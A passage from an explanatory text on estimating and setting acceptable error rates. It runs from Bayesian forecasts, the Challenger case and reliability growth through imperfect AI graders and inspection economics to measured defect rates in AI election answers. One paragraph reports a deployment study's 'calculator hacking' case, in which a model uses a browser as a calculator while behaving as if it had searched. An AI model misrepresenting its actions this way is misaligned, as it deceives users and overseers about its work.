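Suppose similar tools fail in 1% of trials, and the forecaster gives that rate the weight of 100 trials, so it counts as one failure in 100. After 300 trials with no failures, the forecast is (1 + 0)/(100 + 300) = 1/400, or 0.25% per trial. With three failures in the 300, it would be 4/400, or 1%.

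The forecast of 0.25% and the upper bound of 1% can lead to different decisions. If a buyer's present tool fails in 0.8% of trials, the new tool's forecast favours switching, while its upper bound favours keeping the present tool. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in such decisions, and advises statisticians to be candid instead of conservative. The upper bound deserves more attention where a failure could kill someone.

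The weight should depend on how much failure rates vary within the class. If *m* is the average rate and *s* is the standard deviation, a suitable weight is about *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1. When the average is 1%, the weight is about 100 for a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, about 1,100 for 0.3 points, and about 10 for 3 points. The table shows the forecast after 300 clean trials for several base rates and weights.

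| Base rate per trial | Weight of 10 trials | Weight of 100 trials | Weight of 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.025% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 0.16% | 1.25% | 3.8% |

As long as there are no failures, the forecast is proportional to the base rate, so a base rate that is five times too high makes the forecast five times too high. More clean trials shrink the forecast towards zero but don't change that ratio. Failures correct the error much faster. With a weight of 10 and three failures in 300 trials, base rates of 1% and 5% give nearly the same forecasts, 1.0% and 1.1%.

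A wrong class distorts the forecast most when its rate is too low and its weight is large. Suppose the true rate is 1%, but the forecaster chose a class with a rate of 0.1% and gave it a weight of 1,000. After three failures in 300 trials the forecast would be only 0.3%, and after 30 failures in 3,000 it would still be only 0.8%. The forecaster could have noticed the problem after the first 300 trials. A tool with a rate of 0.1% would fail three or more times in 300 trials only about 0.4% of the time, which is a good reason to look for another class.

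The explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 followed a dispute of this kind. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes the disagreement. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. A safety officer had looked up the record of solid-fuel rockets, the type used as the shuttle's boosters, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, since the total included the first flights of new rockets. Management replied that the shuttle belonged in a different class because those rockets carried no crew.

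The shuttle had flown 24 missions before the accident, each with two boosters, without the loss of a shuttle. If a base rate of 1 in 50 is given the weight of 100 rocket flights, those 48 booster flights without a loss lower the forecast to 2/148 per booster, or about 2.7% per mission. This was somewhat pessimistic, since a booster destroyed one shuttle in the program's 135 missions. Management's figure was much less accurate. NASA lost two shuttles in those 135 missions, a rate more than a thousand times what management had claimed.

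Counting the 24 missions as clean was also too generous. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, which the designers had never intended. Officials took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable, and Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. A forecaster who counts only failures ignores the evidence from near misses.

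For AI models, the obvious base rate is the previous model's. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether simulations could give a better forecast. They had a new model, GPT-5.4, write the next reply in real past conversations, and used an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulations forecast the rate after release better than the previous model's rate did for 11 of the 20. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less. The previous model's rate is therefore a good forecast when little has changed, but it can't show whether the rate has changed.

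The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 graded replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live system. They also point out that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

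Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents than for the others. Old chats contain little agentic work, so they are a poor reference class for agents.

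### Reliability growth

Engineers usually repair the faults they find during testing, so by the end of a test the average rate for the whole test is too high. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found a simple way to allow for this. Duane divided all the failures so far by all the test time so far, and plotted this cumulative failure rate against the test time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell close to a straight line, which means that:

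cumulative failure rate = *k* × *t*^(−*a*)

Here *t* is the test time so far, *k* is a constant and *a* is the steepness of the line. The current failure rate is 1 − *a* times the cumulative rate, which is higher because it includes the early failures.

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper contains a test record for a command and control system that can be used to draw such a plot.

| Failures so far | Test time so far | Cumulative failures per 1,000 units of test time |
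|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 4.8 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 2.4 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1.7 |

A line from the first row to the last has a steepness of 0.52. The failure rate at the end of the test is then 0.48 of the cumulative rate, or one failure in about 1,190 units of test time. Littlewood and Strigini's more elaborate model gives one in 1,054 units. On Duane's line, halving the failure rate takes 3.8 times as much total testing, and cutting it to a tenth takes 84 times as much.

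The forecasts are rough even in this well-behaved case. An engineer who drew a line through the first and third rows at the 80th failure would have expected 171 failures by time 74,364, but there were 130.

According to Feynman's report, the shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Duane's line would predict between three and four more in the next 250,000 seconds, or one for every 135 flights of a single engine. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one surprise in that time, or at least one per 500 flights, and counted the known but unsolved problems separately. The line is drawn through only two points, so the two estimates are about as close as could be expected.

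Extrapolating the line can fail for several reasons. Most growth models assume that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. If the tests don't resemble actual use, the line describes the wrong conditions. The improvement may also stop. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running, and note that some systems reach a point where a repair is as likely to do harm as good. When an AI supplier replaces one model with another, a new line has to be fitted, and the error rate can drift even without an announced replacement.

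The method is also little help with very low rates. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. According to the model, they would have to remove 23 to meet the target for flight controls, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to the 342,000 years from the rule of three.)

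### Imperfect graders

All these calculations assume that somebody can tell which trials failed. Inspectors miss defects and reject good items, and so do the AI graders that developers use to mark answers in bulk. Suppose a grader misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of good items. If 1% of a million items contain an error, the grader flags 9,000 of the 10,000 bad items and 9,900 of the 990,000 good ones. The measured error rate is therefore 1.9%, nearly twice the true rate. The overstatement grows as errors become rarer.

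| True error rate per item | Bad items flagged, per million items | Good items flagged, per million items | Rate the grader reports | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.9% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% | 92% |
| 0.01% (100 per million) | 90 | 9,999 | 1.01% | 99.1% |

Between the last two rows, the true error rate falls by a factor of ten, but the reported rate barely changes. A developer who looked only at the reported rate could easily conclude that the improvement had failed.

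If the grader's own error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, this is (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives back the true rate of 1%. But the correction is sensitive to the false-flag rate. If that rate were 0.5%, the same reported 1.89% would mean a true rate of 1.55%, and if it were 1.5%, a true rate of 0.44%. To estimate the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point, people would have to check about 1,500 good items by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the grader's rates from a sample that people have labeled, and giving a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

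Real samples are often much smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The grader wrongly flagged three of 94 negative cases, a rate of 3.2%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Whenever the grader reported a rate below 3.2%, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero because the formula would have given a negative number.

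The correction is also unreliable when the grader can barely tell good items from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the denominator is then close to zero. If a grader flags 25% of bad items and 20% of good ones, the denominator is 0.05, so the correction multiplies any error in the reported rate by 20.

No formula can recover the error rate when the grader flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, an AI grader reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The grader's detection rate was about 20%, measured by kind of defect rather than by individual reply. If it had caught each defect with an independent 20% chance, it would have missed all 23 only 0.6% of the time, so it probably could not detect some kinds of defect at all.

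The rule of three also gives too low a bound when the grader misses errors. If the grader catches a share *d* of errors and flags none in *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(*d* × *n*) instead of 3/*n*. After 300 trials with no flagged errors, the bound is 1.1% if the grader catches 90% of errors and 5% if it catches 20%, compared with 1% for a perfect grader. Wrong reference answers, which some AI test sets contain, make the measured error rate too high, because a correct answer then counts as an error.

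## How the cost of failure sets the acceptable error rate

The acceptable error rate depends on how much damage each error does, how useful the tool is when it works, and what people would use instead. A typist who gets 0.29% of fields wrong is good enough for a mailing list but not for drug doses. A good estimate of a tool's error rate therefore isn't enough to decide whether to use it.

### Fitness for use

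Joseph Juran, an engineer who edited a standard handbook on quality, is best known for defining quality as "fitness for use". By this definition, a product with imperfections can still be a quality product if it does its job. Baudin (2024) points out that the handbook's fifth edition defines quality both as features that meet customers' needs and as freedom from deficiencies, and a product can do well on one and badly on the other.

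Philip Crosby, a former quality manager, defined quality in 1979 as conformance to requirements, according to O'Reilly's *Introduction to Quality Planning*. ISO's 2015 vocabulary, which the European railway agency reproduces in *Quality*, similarly defines it as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements.

The definitions disagree less than they seem to, because ISO counts a need as a requirement even if nobody wrote it down. IAEA's *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005 (ISO 9000)* lists needs that are stated, generally implied or obligatory. A shaft that matches its drawing but jams in the drive therefore fails under both definitions. They disagree about a shaft that is one ten-thousandth of an inch too thick and runs well, since it is fit for use but doesn't meet its stated requirement.

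### Comparing a tool with the best alternative

Juran's two meanings correspond to the two terms of a simple cost comparison. Let *B* be the benefit of using a tool once, after paying for it, *p* the error rate per use, and *L* the loss from one error. On average, each use is worth *B* − *pL*. If *B*′, *p*′ and *L*′ are the same quantities for the best alternative, the tool is worth using when:

*B* − *pL* > *B*′ − *p*′*L*′

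If an error costs the same either way, this becomes:

*p* − *p*′ < (*B* − *B*′) / *L*

The tool can therefore be less accurate than the alternative, by an amount equal to its extra benefit divided by the loss per error.

The process a program would replace is rarely free of errors. People who take values from medical records get 6.57% of fields wrong, according to Garza and colleagues. Suppose a program does the same work for $0.40 less per field. If a wrong value costs $20 to correct, the program can get up to 8.57% of fields wrong, two percentage points more than people do, before it stops saving money. If a wrong value costs $400 to correct, the limit is 6.67%, only 0.1 points more. A program with a 7% error rate is therefore worth using when a correction costs $20 but not when it costs $400, and a buyer who compared it with perfection would reject it in both cases.

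The same calculation can justify paying for more accuracy. Having a second typist enter the same data cuts errors from 0.29% to 0.14% of fields, or about one fewer error in every 670 fields. That is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 670 times as much as typing a field, which is about $33 at five cents a field.

*L* and *L*′ may differ, though, because a program's mistakes might be harder to notice than a clerk's, and unnoticed mistakes usually cost more.

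### Deming's all-or-none rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese industry after the Second World War, applied this kind of reasoning to inspection. When a factory buys parts and some are defective, it can check every part on arrival, check a sample, or check none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out Deming's argument that the cheapest choice is to check either every part or none.

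Let *k*₁ be the cost of checking one part, *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, *k* the cost of a replacement part, and *p* the share of incoming parts that are defective. The average costs per part are:

check every part: *k*₁ + *pk*

check no parts: *p*(*k*₂ + *k*)

Suppose a factory can check every part or none. Checking a part costs *k*₁, and a defect that escapes costs *k*₂ on top of replacing the part. The factory has to replace defective parts either way, so the replacement cost doesn't affect the choice. If a fraction *p* of parts is defective, the two options cost the same when *k*₁ = *pk*₂, so the break-even defect rate is *k*₁/*k*₂. If a check costs $0.50 and an escaped defect costs $50, the break-even rate is 1%. The factory should check every part if its defect rate is above 1% and none if it is below.

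Checking half the parts costs the average of checking all of them and checking none, so it can never cost less than the cheaper of those two options. The table leaves out the cost of replacement parts.

| Defective parts | Cost of checking all 10,000 parts | Cost of checking half | Cost of checking none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $2,750 | $500 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 3% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |

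Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a set cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, and with 60 circuits in a set, the company was wasting nearly $18 on each television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking saved money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked them all. The same rate would have been far too low to justify testing the television maker's circuits.

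The rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, that a defective part always makes the product fail that test, and that replacements are available. It also assumes a stable process. Suppose parts arrive in lots of 1,000, and 0.1% of parts are defective in nine lots out of ten, but 5% are defective in the tenth. The average is 0.59%, so under the rule the factory should check nothing, which would cost an average of $295 per lot. It would do better to check 50 parts from each lot, and the rest only if it finds a defect. The sample would expose about 92% of the bad lots, and the average cost would fall to about $149. Sampling can save money when quality varies between lots, because it shows which lots need checking. Deming therefore wanted factories that had stopped routine inspection to keep checking enough parts to know that the supplier's process was still in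 control.

The calculation also assumes that inspection catches every defect. If a check catches only 60% of defects, it prevents only 60% of the losses, and the break-even rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Checks that miss many defects are therefore worth paying for only when defects are fairly common.

In practice *k*₂, the cost of accepting a defective part, is the hardest number to find. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but objects that this cost is mostly damage to the company's reputation. The cost also rises the further the part travels. A bad part disrupts assembly if workers find it there, sends the whole product to a repair area if the final test catches it, and may injure a customer if it ships. Deming's repair cost covers only defects that the final test catches.

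Sometimes the answer is clear even without a good estimate of *k*₂. Baudin describes a supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective. At $0.50 a check, inspecting every part would pay only if an escaped defect cost more than about $167,000. Checking a sample of 260 parts from each 1,000-part lot would only raise the chance that the lot contains no defects from 99.6% to 99.7%. Baudin instead recommends building simple gauges into the production process to check every part without adding labour.

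### Zero defects and the economic optimum

Deming's rule takes the defect rate as given, but a manufacturer can also pay to lower it. According to the traditional theory, this spending has an optimal level, because prevention gets more expensive as defects get rarer, while the remaining losses get smaller.

In a simple model, keeping the defect rate at *p* costs *c*/*p* per part, and each defect costs *L*. The total cost per part, *c*/*p* + *pL*, is lowest when *p* = √(*c*/*L*), where prevention and failures cost the same. If *c* is $0.005 and *L* is $50, the best defect rate is 1%, and prevention and failures each cost $0.50 per part.

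Crosby argued that the only proper standard is zero defects, because doing the work correctly costs less than scrap, repairs and lost customers.

Ramberg, in Quality Digest, recalls that Motorola found Japanese products to be much better than the traditional curves predicted. The researcher Robert Cole looked into why and found that Japanese managers had realised that poor quality cost far more than people had supposed. By preventing errors at their source, they had also greatly reduced the cost of inspection. Their customers came to expect better quality and were willing to pay for it.

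In the simple version of the theory, suppose a defect costs $500, but the manufacturer's accounts record only $50. The best defect rate is then 0.32%, which would cost the manufacturer $3.16 per part. If it stays at 1%, it pays $5.50 per part, but it would have no reason to change because its accounts would show only $1.00. If prevention also cost a tenth as much as its managers believed, the best rate would be 0.1%.

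The Japanese results are therefore good evidence that the old estimates of the optimal defect rate were too high, but they don't show that the optimum is zero. Ramberg reports Cole's reasons without cost figures, so his account doesn't show how far off the estimates were. In the formula above, the optimum is never zero, but only because *c*/*p* makes the last defect infinitely expensive to prevent. Some real defects can be prevented cheaply and permanently, for example with a fixture that a part fits only one way round, and for those Crosby's standard of zero defects is also the cheapest.

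Baudin reports that some outstanding suppliers of car parts, a mature industry, can now deliver a million consecutive units without a defective one. Baudin doesn't expect such results from new products or from high technology, where a product is obsolete by the time its process has matured. Zero defects is a sensible target for a part that a factory will make the same way for years, but reaching it could cost far more than the defects would for a product that will change in six months.

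### Error budgets

Many software teams set a reliability target below 100% and treat the remainder as an allowance for failure. Google's engineers popularised this practice under the name "error budget". If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%. A 30-day period has 43,200 minutes, so the service can be down for about 43 of them.

| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
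|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

New releases cause many outages, so the team uses the budget to decide how fast to change its software. While some budget remains, the developers can release new features and accept that a few will break something. Once it is used up, they release only urgent repairs and security fixes, and work on reliability until the service is back within its target. If a bad release takes the service down for 15 minutes, a team with a 99.9% target can have two in 30 days and stay within its budget, but not three. With a 99.99% target, a single one uses more than three times the budget.

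Comparing costs helps to choose the target. If a service earns $200,000 a month and loses sales in proportion to its downtime, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would save at most $180 a month, which wouldn't pay for an hour or two of an engineer's time. The same improvement could be worth the expense for a hospital's records system, where the loss from a minute of downtime may be much greater.

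Too little downtime can also cause trouble. When one of Google's internal services had done better than its target for a whole quarter, its engineers deliberately took it down for a short time, because other teams had begun to build systems on the assumption that it would never fail.

A downtime budget counts every minute equally, which is a weakness. Forty minutes of downtime on a Sunday night uses up as much of the budget as forty minutes during a sale, though the losses may differ a hundredfold. Teams can reduce the problem by counting failed requests instead of minutes, so that an outage in a busy period uses up more of the budget.

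### When the average misleads

The cost comparison works well when errors are frequent enough, and losses small enough, for the average loss to be close to the actual loss. It is much less reliable for a rare and very large loss.

Suppose a tool saves a small firm $2 per use but has a one-in-a-million chance per use of causing a $1 million loss. The average loss is $1 per use, so at 200,000 uses a year the firm gains $200,000 a year on average. In about 82% of years nothing goes wrong and the firm gains $400,000. In the other 18% it loses at least $1 million, and if it has only $500,000 in reserve, it goes bankrupt. The chance that this happens within five years is 63%.

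The average is still the right guide for anyone who can spread the risk. An insurer covering a thousand such firms would see about 200 losses a year and could plan for them. If the insurer charged $1.30 per use, the firm would keep a fairly safe $0.70 per use, or $140,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm should also consider the chance of ruin, because it could go bankrupt before the gains accumulate.

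The error rate is also hard to establish. The tool breaks even at two failures per million uses. If the firm has used it 300,000 times without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 per million, and at that rate the average loss would be $10 per use, five times the saving. It would take 1.5 million uses without a failure, or seven and a half years, to show that the rate is below break-even. Until then, the firm cannot tell from its records whether the tool is worth using, though they will probably look excellent, as the shuttle's did before Challenger.

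### Targets that depend on severity

Where a failure can kill people, regulators usually set a maximum rate for each level of harm rather than leave the decision to a comparison of averages. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives these limits for failures of aircraft systems.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight-hour, for each failure condition |
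|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed error rate by a factor of 100. The expected harm from errors would be the same at every level if each level were 100 times as bad as the one below it.

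The figure of one in a billion applies to each way a system could cause a catastrophe, not to the whole aircraft. It comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of them. It therefore wanted system failures to cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which was one per billion flight-hours.

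The FAA adds that these limits are not goals for the accident rate. The world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, by Boeing's count. If every jet had 100 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, system failures alone would have caused about eight catastrophes that year. Boeing lists only 31 fatal accidents from all causes over ten years, so real systems must do much better than the limits require.

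Nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion, so engineers usually calculate it from the probabilities of failures that would have to happen together. In one of the FAA's examples, one component has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight, and another has a 1 in 250 chance of having already failed unnoticed. The chance of both is one in a billion. The FAA still rejects the design, because the chance of such a hidden failure must be no more than 1 in 1,000. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. These rules protect passengers against errors in the calculation.

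Industrial plants use a similar scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level applies to a single safety function, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the bands for these levels from IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, which follows IEC 61508 on this point.

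| Level | Probability of failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

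The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so a failure rate quoted for a SIL is meaningless without its denominator. *Control systems*, from the UK's safety regulator HSE, also treats one dangerous failure per billion hours as the lowest rate that anyone can claim for a system in continuous use.

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the harm. IEC (2022), the body that publishes the standard, gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years if nothing stopped it. A safety function that fails once in 80 demands would reduce that to one death in about 800 years. If society would tolerate only one in 10,000 years, the function could fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. (One label on the same slide puts the factor of 80 in SIL 2, but by the standard's own bands it belongs in SIL 1.)

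The acceptable error rate depends as much on how often a system has to work as on how severe a failure would be. Lundteigen and colleagues consider a valve that must open to release gas when the pressure rises too high, with a mechanical backup that fails about once in 100 times. They set the tolerable rate for both failing together at once in 10,000 years. If the pressure rises too high twice a year, the valve can fail at most once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2. If it happens 20 times a year, the limit is once in 2,000, which is SIL 3. The accident is equally severe in both cases, but the second valve needs a tenth of the error rate per use because it is used ten times as often.

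When a safety function relies on an operator responding to an alarm, HSE assumes the operator will typically fail one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best, so the function can barely reach SIL 2.

A failure rate calculated from how often parts wear out also leaves out design mistakes. IEC's slides cite a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of them to a faulty specification and more than 60% to errors people made before the system went into service. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes working methods as well as a failure rate for each level, and the methods cover both software and hardware.

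## Counting defects in AI answers, and the rates measured so far

A buyer who knows that a tool pays for itself below a 7% error rate still has to decide what counts as an error. An engineering drawing gives the limits a shaft must meet, but AI answers have no equivalent, so whoever tests them has to write the specification. Studies of chatbots' election answers in 2026 reported defect rates from 5% to 90%, in large part because the researchers wrote different specifications.

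### What an answer has to satisfy

An AI answer can be false, unsupported by its source, incomplete or out of date, and an answer without one of these defects can still have another. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a maintenance report that mentions an overheated motor but gives no cause. A model that summarises the report should give the cause as unknown. If it gives a cooling system failure as the cause and happens to be right, the answer is true but unsupported. If a model correctly copies an old deadline from an official page that nobody has updated, the answer is supported but out of date.

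A test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, shows most clearly how each requirement affects the defect rate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the institute's researchers asked six AI models 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states. The models could search the web and gave 900 answers in English. For each question, the researchers had first listed everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law.

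| Specification | English answers that fail it |
|---|---|
| Not contradicted by the official rules, ignoring out-of-date answers | 6% |
| Accurate and current | 12% |
| Accurate, current and complete | 29% |

De la Fuente and colleagues treat the 12% as the share of answers that could seriously mislead a voter. Their grading guide, however, defines an incomplete answer as one that gets the core right but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Under that definition, any of the 29% could cause someone to lose their vote.

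The researchers also asked five leading questions per state, each containing a false claim, and no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. But Meta's Muse Spark hedged or answered ambiguously on 22% of the English questions, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 18%. If failing to correct the claim counts as a defect, Muse Spark's rate rises from at most 4% of answers to at least 22%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) applied this stricter standard, and chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. An expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic", so a 25% failure rate may still compare well with that of people searching for themselves.

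Counting defects also requires a rule for refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined some questions on a graduate-level science test because of its safety restrictions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93% accuracy when it passed those questions to another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 56% when it counted the refusals as failures. The 93% figure is the better guide for customers whose software switches models automatically, and the 56% figure for those who have only Fable 5.

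### From claims to answers

The unit is usually the answer, because that is what the user reads and acts on. Each claim in the answer can be counted as an opportunity for a defect. Errors build up over the claims in an answer as defects do over the steps of a production process. If errors are independent and each claim has probability *p* of being wrong, the share of *k*-claim answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

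| Error rate per claim | Answers with an error, 5 claims each | 20 claims each | 50 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.5% |

A model that is right on 99% of its claims therefore makes at least one error in about two out of five long answers. If errors cluster, as they did on the insurance forms, fewer answers contain an error.

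Converting a published error rate per answer into a rate per claim requires a guess about how many claims each answer contains. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. If each answer contained ten independent claims, 4.4% of claims would be wrong, and with twenty it would be 2.2%. Both figures are within the 2% to 7% error rate per item for people interpreting records or building spreadsheets.

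Claims are also hard to count. Suppose a chatbot states that the polling station at the library opens at 7 a.m. and closes at 8 p.m., but it closes at 7 p.m. A grader could count one claim (the whole sentence), two (the opening and closing times) or three (the times and the place). The error rate per claim would then be 100%, 50% or 33%. As with DPMO, two rates per claim are comparable only if the graders split sentences the same way.

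A rate per claim also misses omissions, because an omission isn't a claim. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 16% of voting answers incomplete or unclear, their largest group of defects, and many of those answers would pass a check of every sentence. Counting defects in software has the same problem when needed code was never written. The researchers' list of what each answer should contain solves the problem for AI answers, because a grader can treat each item as an opportunity and mark it present or missing.

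Rates per answer favour tools that make fewer claims. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing some written summaries with lists of links around February 2026, and the change seemed more pronounced for election questions. A list of links contains almost no statements that could be false, so the change would have lowered a count of false statements whether or not voters were better informed.

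### Fields extracted from documents

Data extraction is the easiest kind of AI work to grade because it is the most like filling in a form. Megahed and colleagues had two small, cheap models extract the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years from 30 US vehicle recall notices. Four reviewers, who didn't know which model had produced which results, checked each value against the notice and rated it from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct). They gave the top rating 710 times out of 720, or 98.6%. Counting the other ten ratings as defects gives a rate of about 13,900 per million.

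However, the reviewers were rating the same 180 extracted values (30 notices, three fields and two models). Each value was rated four times. The reviewers agreed on 174 values, and all ten lower ratings fell on the other six, so the defect rate per value depends on how many reviewers have to object for a value to count as a defect.

| Rule for calling a value defective | Defective values | Defects per million values |
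|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer rated it below 5 | 6 of 180 | 33,300 |
| More than half of the reviewers rated it below 5 | 1 of 180 | 5,600 |

That one value came from a notice about certain Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, which referred readers elsewhere for the list of models. The AI left the field for vehicle models blank. Three reviewers rated this as incorrect and the fourth as mostly correct. Megahed and colleagues consider the blank defensible because Peterbilt and Kenworth are brands, not models, which would reduce the number of clearly defective values to zero.

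The sample is also too small to support a low rate. The reviewers rated all 60 extracted manufacturers as correct, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the error rate per value. Applying the rule to all 240 ratings would give 1.25%, but these are repeated ratings of the same 60 values. Even the 5% bound assumes that the two models fail independently, and a confusing notice could easily mislead both.

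These models seem to have done better than the people who got 6.57% of fields wrong when they took values from medical records. But the models had an easier task, because a recall notice is short and names the manufacturer outright, while a medical record may run to hundreds of pages.

In a second test, a larger model filled in factsheets about research papers, and 21 authors rated 45 factsheets on their own work. They rated every summary as correct or mostly correct, but the share was lower for harder fields, at 78% for key equations and 43% (6 of 14) for type of data in papers on reliability. The model didn't cause all the problems. The website displayed equations badly, which drew comments on twelve factsheets, and the search had fetched papers that didn't fit the categories. Megahed and colleagues recommend checking each field separately instead of relying on one overall accuracy figure.

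### Answers to voters' questions

The most widely reported error rate of late 2026 came from a study for Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit. Researchers asked seven AI services common election questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), gives the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, and McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

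In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. The project had collected 151,872 answers by then, but Gardner's announcement doesn't give the size of the October sample, so the uncertainty around these rates is unknown.

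Error rates on voting questions differed widely between services. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from all seven services, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore a poor forecast for any one service, much as 10.8% was for the wooden handles.

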